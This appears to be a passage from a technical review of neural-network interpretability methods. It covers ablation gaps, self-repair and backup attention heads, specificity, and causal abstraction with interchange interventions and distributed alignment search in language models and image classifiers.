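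Like Li and Subramani, Han and colleagues found that the highest-scoring neurons are fairly specific, and that specificity declines as the sets grow. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons caused a drop 13 times as large in the same domain as in other domains, but for the top 5% the drop was only 2.6 times as large. The two studies treated individual examples differently. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all examples of a task, so their sets can include neurons that matter greatly on a few examples and not at all on the rest.

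### Neurons for Chinese and English

The evidence for a double dissociation can also depend on how researchers select the neurons. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English in 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by activation times slope, zeroed the top fraction for each language, and measured the loss on new sentences in both languages.

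Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the average loss per token rose by 10.7 nats on a Chinese sentence and 0.5 nats on an English one. Removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five models, so only those showed a full double dissociation.

Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons in nine of the models by how much more active they were in one language than in the other. With this ranking, Chinese and English neurons were each selective in seven of the nine models. By these counts the asymmetry disappears, though Wu and colleagues describe it as reversed. The two rankings select different neurons because a neuron can be very active in one language without much affecting the loss. Each test used only 12 new sentences per language, so some individual results might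 change with more data.

Differences in fragility might explain why the first ranking favoured Chinese. Suppose that removing either language's neurons raises the loss by 3 nats on that language and by 1 on the other, and that the loss on Chinese rises by a further 2.5 nats in both cases because the models are worse at Chinese. Removing the Chinese neurons then raises the loss by 5.5 nats on Chinese and 1 on English, a difference of 4.5 in the expected direction. Removing the English neurons raises it by 3 on English and 3.5 on Chinese, a difference of −0.5. Chinese would look localisable and English would not, even though the two sets of neurons are equally selective.

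The extra 2.5 nats raise one difference and lower the other, so they cancel when the two are added. The sum is 4, as it would be if the languages were equally fragile. In the real data, this sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, so which language suffered more did depend on which neurons were removed. A positive sum is still a weaker result than a double dissociation. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the English neurons harmed Chinese more than English, but the sum was positive because removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English by an even larger margin.

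### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Even perfect specificity can mislead us about what a component does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a processor whose workings engineers fully understand. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

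Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 (11%) stopped one or two games. Some of these removals stopped only one game, so a researcher could conclude that a particular transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The simulation is deterministic, so the result is not due to noise, and most randomly chosen transistors would not show the same selectivity.

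Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of the circuits that add numbers, and none is specialised for a game. Disabling a transistor may affect only Donkey Kong because it is the only one of the three games that needs a certain operation while it starts. Another game that needs the same operation would fail too, so the apparent specialisation depends on which games the researchers tested.

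Jonas and Kording partly agree with the objection that the experiment used poor tasks and that better lesion designs would reveal more. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if they had isolated a single function, for example by making the processor repeat one mathematical operation at every step. They also accept that removing larger parts, such as the whole graphics chip, might show roughly where functions are located, but they regard location as only a first step towards understanding.

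Researchers can isolate functions much more easily in a language model than in a brain. To test whether some neurons serve addition, they could ablate them and compare the damage to addition in digits, in words and inside computer code with the damage to subtracting or copying the same numbers. Ablating neurons that merely promote numerical answers should affect all of these tasks, while ablating neurons for addition should affect only addition. But a neuron that detects a request to add and a neuron that carries the one from the units to the tens could both pass this test, although they compute different things.

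## Does a small gap show that components are not involved?

A task may use certain components even if removing them does no more damage than removing random ones, because the rest of the network can sometimes supply what they supplied. When it can, researchers are wrong to infer from a small gap that the task does not use those components.

### Two heads that supply the same answer

Suppose a model has to choose between two names. Its logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's, and heads A and B can each add 6 to it. Head C has nothing to do with the task. In one version of the model, A and B each always add 6, while in another, B adds 6 only if A has not.

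| Heads removed | Logit difference, A and B both active | Logit difference, B active only without A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 6 |
| A and C | 6 | 6 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

With two possible answers and a logit difference of $d$, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-d})$, which is 0.000006 nats at 12, 0.0025 at 6 and 0.69 at 0. Removing A or B alone therefore raises the loss by at most 0.0025 nats in either version, but removing both reduces the model to guessing. The interaction between two components measures this:

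$$I(A,B) = D(\{A,B\}) - D(\{A\}) - D(\{B\})$$

It is about 0.69 nats for A and B, and zero for A and C. In the second version, ablating B or C alone doesn't distinguish them, but ablating each jointly with A does.

When both heads are active, a researcher could also detect the redundancy by measuring the logit difference, which falls from 12 to 6 after one head is removed. This doesn't work for a backup that is completely inactive until the first head is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that such a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, slope and single-ablation effect. When they do, no score based on those measurements in the intact model can tell them apart.

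Ablating random sets is unlikely to reveal the pair either. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a random pair has a 1 in 10,296 chance of being A and B. Testing every pair is feasible in a small model, but there are 487,344 sets of three.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *self-repair*, later components change their outputs after an ablation, which partly makes up for the loss. This happens within the same forward pass, the single run of the network that produces a prediction, so the weights don't change.

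The first known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to name the recipient of an object. Three of them, the name-mover heads, normally attend to the recipient's name and copy it to the output. Mean-ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name-movers, took over the copying. Someone who saw only the 5% drop would have wrongly concluded that the name-mover heads were not involved.

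McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern in Chinchilla 7B, a much larger model. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the logit that the ablation would otherwise have removed. At layer 23 of 32, the size of that layer's contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top prediction and lowered it less after the ablation.

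Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B's developers did not use dropout, so it cannot be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

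Part of this repair comes from normalisation and needs no backup at all. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the number that the model divides it by before computing the logits falls from $S$ to $S'$, and every remaining contribution grows. The change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Researchers can remove this source of repair by holding the divisor fixed, as in the earlier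 normalisation example.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even if ablation underestimated their effects by a large fraction, they would usually still rank near the top. Components near the cutoff could still be wrongly included or excluded.

### Measuring backups after the first heads are gone

Gong and colleagues re-examined the three name-mover heads in 2026. On their prompts, ablating these heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

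They also tested whether the backups' response preserved the answer. When they ablated the name-movers and prevented the backups from responding by holding them at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grew after they removed the name-movers. By this measure, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when ranked by single ablations in the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was only 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage that does. This growth correlated positively with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head. The average correlation was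 only 0.12, though, so the method is much less reliable outside the circuit where researchers already knew the backups.

Single ablations can even reverse the order of importance. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a standard example in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so her throw seems to have made no difference. Philosophers identify her throw as the cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits.

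Vaidyanathan and colleagues did the same in the network by holding some later components at their normal values during an intervention. With the usual score, the backup name-movers had an effect of 0.74 and the name-movers only 0.14. When the researchers averaged over many choices of components to hold fixed, the name-movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

### Spare parts or counterweights

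A component can reduce the damage from an ablation through its normal operation, without being a backup that activates only when another component fails. Suppose one head adds 1 to a logit and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the first head's role. The ablation correctly measures the first head's net contribution but greatly understates how much it adds directly.

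In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the repair to two heads of this kind, which normally lower the score of the name that the name-movers promote. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured 240 combinations of ablated heads on the same task and ranked the interaction between the name-movers and these two opposing heads first.

Components often oppose each other even in unablated models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern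 between adjacent layers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied that signal with a number $\lambda$, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they take the values for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct answer. If a direction switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. They found that a straight line fitted well:

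$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and $\gamma$ is the slope. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of them, so those 52 contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well.

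For the recipient task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line with a negative slope. Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this. Their eight backup heads were already active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57 to the logit difference. That contribution rose gradually as more name-movers were removed, and reached 1.68 without the name-movers. The evidence for a general law is weaker, because Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task with a one-word answer and chose directions linked to words such as "true" and "false".

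### Removing a neuron or removing a direction

Redundancy can also spread a single piece of information over many neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the residual stream along the same direction $d$, a vector of length 1. Together they add 10. Removing one neuron leaves 9.9, which later layers will hardly notice. A researcher can instead remove the direction from the combined output $x$:

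$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

This sets the total along $d$ to zero, regardless of which neurons contributed to it. It therefore tests whether the model needs anything along this direction, whereas the first experiment tests whether the model needs this neuron.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, ablated both individual units and their corresponding directions in a language model with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each MLP block's parameter budget went to units that compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words. Removing its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal norm. For a second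 unit, which responded to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

Oskin concludes that the features are in use even though no single unit is necessary, and that ablating units in a redundant network understates their importance. The result does show that whether an experiment finds anything can depend on whether it tests a unit or a direction. But the random control is weak, because two directions of equal norm can carry different amounts of activation, and the tested direction may carry a large constant. A fairer control would make a change of the same size in another direction. The damage was also only 1.6 times as concentrated on function words for the first unit, and 4.2 times as concentrated on the relevant positions for the second.

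A gap can also be small because removing random units does nearly as much damage as removing the targeted ones, as in Oskin's ablations of larger groups. Removing all the logical units in the network raised the loss by 5.16 nats, compared with about 3.5 for the sum of the effects of removing them one layer at a time. Removing an equal number of random ordinary units raised it by 4.63 nats. The gap is only 0.53 nats, although either removal severely damages the model. Earlier in training, the same two removals raised the loss by 3.20 and 1.11 nats, a gap of 2.09. Both groups became more important as training continued, but the gap shrank because the importance of the random units increased more.

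### Selective neurons that seem not to matter

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one category than to others. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne and colleagues (2022) removed highly selective neurons from four image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet101. Performance dropped only slightly, and in some cases not at all, even though methods that train a simple classifier on a network's activations tend to rank such neurons as the most important. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), removing class-selective neurons from a trained ResNet-50 did less damage than removing random neurons, so the ablation gap was negative.

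One reading of a small gap is that selectivity is a poor guide to what a network uses. The best evidence for this comes from training experiments rather than ablation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training loss that raised or lowered selectivity across the whole network, and found that selectivity was neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This does not show that a network with selective neurons doesn't use them, because a network trained differently may solve the task in another way.

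A small gap may instead mean that removing single neurons and measuring overall accuracy is a poor test of whether the network uses them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) removed a neuron that responded to beds from a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but the network became much worse at recognising places that contain beds. If the categories are equally common, a fall of 0.2 points in overall accuracy corresponds to a combined loss of 73 points across the individual categories, which is enough for serious damage to a few of them.

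Gains in other categories can also hide the damage. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) examines 597 selective neurons in AlexNet whose removal improved overall performance. Removing such a neuron typically made the network slightly worse at that neuron's own category and better at the others.

Both readings are partly right. Some selective neurons are critical to their categories and many are not. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between a neuron's selectivity and the largest accuracy drop its removal caused in any one category. Redundancy among single neurons can't fully explain this, because Hayne and colleagues also removed neurons in groups and still found only a weak relationship between the neurons the classifiers picked out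 and those whose removal did damage. Selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage better. A selective neuron that is rarely or weakly active contributes little to later layers, so the size of a component's contribution affects small gaps as much as large ones.

### What a null result licenses

Researchers have to check that an ablation removed what it was meant to remove before they interpret a null result. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an attempt to erase a true-or-false signal from a model's activations. A classifier could still recover the signal at layer 24 with a score of 0.913 after four directions were removed and 0.997 after eight, where 1 is perfect. The model's behaviour did not change, but because the information was still available, the paper calls the result "uninterpretable rather than negative".

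If the ablation worked, a null result supports the narrow claim that the model can keep its score within a stated margin without these components, on these inputs, with this replacement value and the rest of the network intact. The margin matters because a noisy experiment can miss a real effect, and the score must have room to fall. To argue that the components play no part in the task, a researcher would also have to check for damage when removing them together with likely backups, when preventing later components from responding, and when removing any direction they share with other components. No set of tests can cover every combination, but each test that finds no damage makes hidden redundancy less likely.

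The ablation gap can therefore mislead in both directions. Zeroing four nearly constant values destroyed LLaMA2-7B's performance, though those values carried almost no information about the text, while removing the three heads that write the answer in GPT-2 small had almost no effect. Components that matter little when removed one at a time can also matter a lot when removed together. Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP block after the first from GPT-2 small without losing good performance on the recipient task, but when they removed all of those blocks at once, the model could no longer do the task.

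## What would show that the components carry out the computation?

An ablation gap can show that a set of components affects the output. Under interventionism, an influential view of causation, that already makes the set a cause. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that, on this view, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. By this standard, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and the power supply of the computer that runs it are both causes of the model's predictions.

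Components carry out a computation only if their values represent a particular quantity and the rest of the network uses them as that quantity, so showing that they affect the output is not enough. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) sets out a theory for testing such claims. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when it correctly predicts what the network does, both on ordinary inputs and after matching interventions on the algorithm and the network.

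### An algorithm, an alignment and a swap

The high-level algorithm is a small set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from others. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one does. An obvious algorithm for this has two intermediate variables:

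$$E_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad E_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad \text{output} = [E_1 = E_2]$$

A statement in square brackets is True if it holds and False if it doesn't. For the input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), $E_1$ is True and $E_2$ is False, so the output is False.

A network could get every answer right without computing $E_1$ or $E_2$, because there are only 81 possible inputs and it could have memorised them all. To find out whether it uses the algorithm, we need a hypothesis about where it represents each variable, which Geiger and colleagues call an alignment. An alignment assigns each variable its own group of neurons and leaves out the rest. It also translates each group's activations into a value of the variable. The translation usually discards detail, because many activation patterns can mean that the first pair doesn't match.

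Researchers can obtain the translation by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. The group's activations on each input then stand for the variable's value on that input. If the group has the same activations on two inputs where the variable has different values, the alignment is wrong.

The test is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations of the group aligned with $E_1$. The researcher then runs the network on the base, but replaces the group's activations with the recorded ones during the run, so that the later layers compute from those. The matching step in the algorithm is to run it on the base with $E_1$ set to the value it takes on the source.

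Let $N(b, H \leftarrow s)$ be the network's output on base $b$ when the group $H$ has its activations from source $s$, and let $A(b, V \leftarrow s)$ be the algorithm's output after the same swap of variable $V$. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of $n$ swaps on which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b_i, H \leftarrow s_i) = A(b_i, V \leftarrow s_i)\big]$$

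The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA only measures how often the network agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs. Using different inputs makes the test much harder, because the algorithm must predict the network's output from a combination of activations that may never occur naturally. Exact abstraction requires agreement on every swap, including swaps of several variables at once, and IIA measures how close a network comes to that.

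### Ablation as an on/off switch

Geiger and colleagues show that an ablation study is a special case of this framework in which the algorithm has only three variables: the input, the output and a switch $Z$.

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{the network's normal output} & \text{if } Z = 0 \\ \text{a specified degraded output} & \text{if } Z = 1 \end{cases}$$

Ablating the components corresponds to setting $Z$ to 1. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if and only if the ablation produces the degraded behaviour the researcher specified. For the 20 suspected French neurons in the earlier example, that behaviour might be worse predictions on French text and unchanged predictions on other text.

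Such an experiment can confirm only that this three-variable algorithm is correct. The algorithm's only variable for the neurons records whether they are intact. It has no variable for anything they might represent, such as the grammatical gender of a noun. Geiger and colleagues write that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept, but "do not characterize how that concept is used".

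Comparing the targeted set with random sets doesn't add the missing variable. Each random set has its own switch, and the ablation gap shows that the targeted set's switch has a larger effect. Perfect specificity doesn't add the variable either. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong fits a three-variable algorithm exactly, even though it has no role specific to that game.

Tests of sufficiency have the same form. When researchers keep a circuit and ablate everything else, $Z$ indicates whether the rest of the network is ablated, and the algorithm specifies which behaviour remains. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, comes closer to testing content. Researchers replace a component's value with its value on another input for which the proposed variable has the same value, then measure how much performance remains. Geiger and colleagues still describe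 this method with the three-variable algorithm, because causal scrubbing never changes a variable in the proposed algorithm to see whether the network's output changes to match.

### Zeroing and swapping in the same network

To illustrate the framework, Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that solves hierarchical equality with the algorithm above. Two numbers represent each shape. In the first hidden layer, four neurons align with $E_1$ and another four with $E_2$. The $E_1$ neurons encode the differences between the first two shapes' numbers, so all four are zero if the shapes match and at least one is positive if they don't.

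Let $p$ be the total activation of the four neurons for the first pair, and $q$ the total for the second pair. The later layers in effect answer False when

$$|p - q| > (1 - \varepsilon)(p + q)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the values $p = 2$ and $q = 0$ give 2 > 1.8, so the answer is False. The values $p = 2$ and $q = 3$ give 1 and 4.5, so the answer is True. If both are zero, neither side is larger and the answer is again True.

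Suppose a researcher suspects that the first four neurons compute $E_1$ and sets them to zero. These neurons are normally zero when the first pair matches, so the later layers now treat every input as if its first pair matched. If each shape is equally likely, the first pair matches on a third of inputs, and the network is still right on those. On the rest, $E_1$ has the wrong value and the answer flips. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 33%, below the 56% that a network would score by always answering True.

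Other replacement values give quite different results for the same four neurons:

| Activations of the four neurons | What they mean to the later layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | The truth about the first pair | 100% |
| Zero | The first pair matches | 33% |
| Their averages | The first pair doesn't match | 67% |
| Their values on another random input | Whether that input's first pair matches | 56% |

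These drops are all large, but they are equally consistent with the neurons computing $E_1$, storing the identity of the first shape, or storing the final answer. Zeroing the four neurons for the *second* pair also lowers accuracy to 33%, so the size of the drop doesn't show which pair the neurons relate to.

A swap can distinguish these hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues take (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) as the base and (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) as the source. The first pair in the source doesn't match, so under the algorithm, swapping in the source's activations should make $E_1$ False. Since $E_2$ is already False in the base, the output should then be True. The network does output True, even though the correct answer for both inputs is False.

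This result rules out the hypothesis that the neurons store the final answer, because the source's final answer is False. It doesn't rule out the hypothesis that they store the first shape, since replacing the base's first triangle with a square would also make the output True. A source that begins with two squares would rule it out. If the neurons stored the first shape, the base's first pair would again become mismatched and the output would be True. The network outputs False, because two squares match just as two triangles do.

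| What the neurons supposedly hold | Predicted output, source begins square, triangle | Predicted output, source begins square, square | IIA over all pairs of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair matches | True | False | 100% |
| The first shape | True | True | 56% |
| The final answer (second pair of the source matches) | False | True | 56% |
| The network's actual output | True | False | |

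A score of 56% is no evidence for the rival hypotheses. Swapping neurons that had no effect would also score 56% for $E_1$, because the base and source have the same value of $E_1$ in 56% of cases, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change. The correct hypothesis scored 100% when Geiger and colleagues checked every possible combination, which meant 6,561 pairings of base and source for swaps of one variable and 531,441 combinations for swaps of both variables from separate sources.

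### What a swap would do to a massive activation

In the swap test, exchanging the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B between two unrelated texts should change almost nothing, unlike zero ablation. These activations are so nearly constant that the largest would typically differ by only about 8% between the texts, and even replacing them with their averages did almost no damage.

Suppose zeroing these values destroys the model's performance, and someone concludes that they encode whether a text is in French or English. If that is right, replacing the values from an English text with those from a French text will make the model continue as if it were reading French. If the model still continues in English, the claim is wrong, however large the ablation gap is.

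Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching has no effect if both inputs produce the same value. They call part of a network's activation space dormant if swapping its values between real inputs hardly changes the output, but setting it to some other value can change the output substantially. Massive activations appear to fit this definition. In a description of the model as an algorithm, such a value should be a constant that the rules use rather than a variable that depends on the input.

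### Finding an alignment by training

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own neurons, which is rarely true of a network that learned from data. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network of the same shape on hierarchical equality, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. The variables lay along directions that each involved many neurons.

A method called distributed alignment search looks for such directions. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, it changes the base activations $h_b$ to

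$$h' = h_b + (h_s \cdot v - h_b \cdot v)\,v$$

where $h_s$ contains the activations on the source. This gives the base the source's value along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. The method starts with an arbitrary direction and adjusts it by gradient descent until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. For several variables, it learns a rotation of the whole layer and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable. In the trained equality network, Geiger and colleagues found a rotation under which the algorithm was an exact abstraction.

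Searching for an alignment means looking for one that makes the network's outputs match the algorithm's, so a high IIA might reflect the search's flexibility instead of a computation that the network already performed. The hand-built example avoided this risk.

### Can an alignment fit any algorithm?

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this risk is unlimited if the alignment can take any form. A rotation is one way to re-describe a layer's activations, but any reversible function works. Researchers can apply the function to the activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and apply the reverse function to get activations that the network can continue from. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this function to be simple.

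Their theorem applies to any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, provided that four further conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some activations exist that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to every variable.

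Under these conditions, some alignment always makes the algorithm fit the network perfectly. After a swap, the activations still contain enough information to determine the algorithm's output, and the reverse function can turn them into activations that make the network produce that output. The alignment then performs the computation, and the network only has to pass on the result.

The proof shows that such an alignment exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignments of increasing complexity, using small reversible neural networks for the flexible ones. On hierarchical equality, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, which would suggest that the network no longer stored the two equalities separately in that layer. Flexible alignments gave nearly perfect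 IIA in every layer, so IIA no longer indicated where the network stored the equalities separately. The most complex alignment reached over 80% IIA even in a network with random weights.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of naming the recipient of an object. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Flexible alignments reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

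Sutter and colleagues found one algorithm that none of their alignments could fit. It copies the first input of hierarchical equality and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% even with flexible alignments. The hidden layer does seem to contain the first input, and they attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their alignments. In practice, a flexible alignment cannot fit every algorithm, but a failure may be due to the alignment as much as to the network.

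### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Even a simple alignment can mislead, as Makelov and colleagues show with a tiny network. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and adds them up with different weights:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The network copies its input through $h_3$. Changing $h_1$ has no effect on the output, because its weight is zero. A nonzero $h_2$ would affect the output, but $h_2$ is always zero.

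Now suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and a researcher swaps the activations along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The source exceeds the base by 4 in $h_1$ and by 0 in $h_2$, and the swap splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's output. This happens for any two numbers, so IIA is perfect. But the direction excludes $h_3$, the only route the number normally takes to the output. The swap uses the variation in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, to activate $h_2$, which is normally inactive.

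Makelov and colleagues argue that this can easily happen in the MLP blocks of language models. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect the output. On the task of naming the recipient, they searched for a direction that encodes whether the recipient's name comes first or second. They ran one search in an MLP block that earlier work had found to contribute little and another in the residual stream. They then swapped values between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

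| What they swapped | Fall in the logit difference | Predictions that changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A 100% fall in the logit difference would leave the two names equally likely on average. Swapping the entire MLP block slightly strengthened the original prediction, but swapping one direction within it removed almost half of the difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that cannot affect the output was removed. As in the tiny network, the swap seems to have depended on variation that normally has no effect on the model's output.

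In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, object to calling these effects illusions, since the effects are facts about how the network responds. They also argue that the test for an illusion would reject $h_3$ in the tiny network. Removing the ineffective part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

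That calculation uses the vector at its reduced length. If a researcher rescales it to length 1, as the swap formula requires, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. But the misleading direction then also passes, because removing its ineffective part leaves a vector that points the same way. So the tiny network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that the network's division into used and unused directions is artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange their roles.

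The reply is stronger on the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues count an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. The fall in the logit difference can also exaggerate an effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the prediction halfway can still be important. Both points are reasonable, but it matters more that swapping all of the MLP block's activations did not move the prediction towards the other name.

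The two groups largely agree about where the model keeps the order of the names. Wu and colleagues also obtained an IIA of about 4% in the MLP block and about 70% in the residual stream. They obtained about 48% in the output of the attention block in the same layer. But swapping a direction in any one of that block's 12 heads gave 0%, and the two heads that earlier work had identified gave less than 20% together. Like single ablations, swaps in single components can miss a quantity that a network spreads over many components.

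Wu and colleagues criticise another experiment by Makelov and colleagues for fitting a direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. To pass this test, the direction only has to make the model return the source's answer. The corresponding algorithm, which copies the source's answer, would fit almost any model that gives an answer, and does not explain how the model finds that answer.

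### Many algorithms in one network

A further objection is that an explanation may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation that meets the field's standards, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

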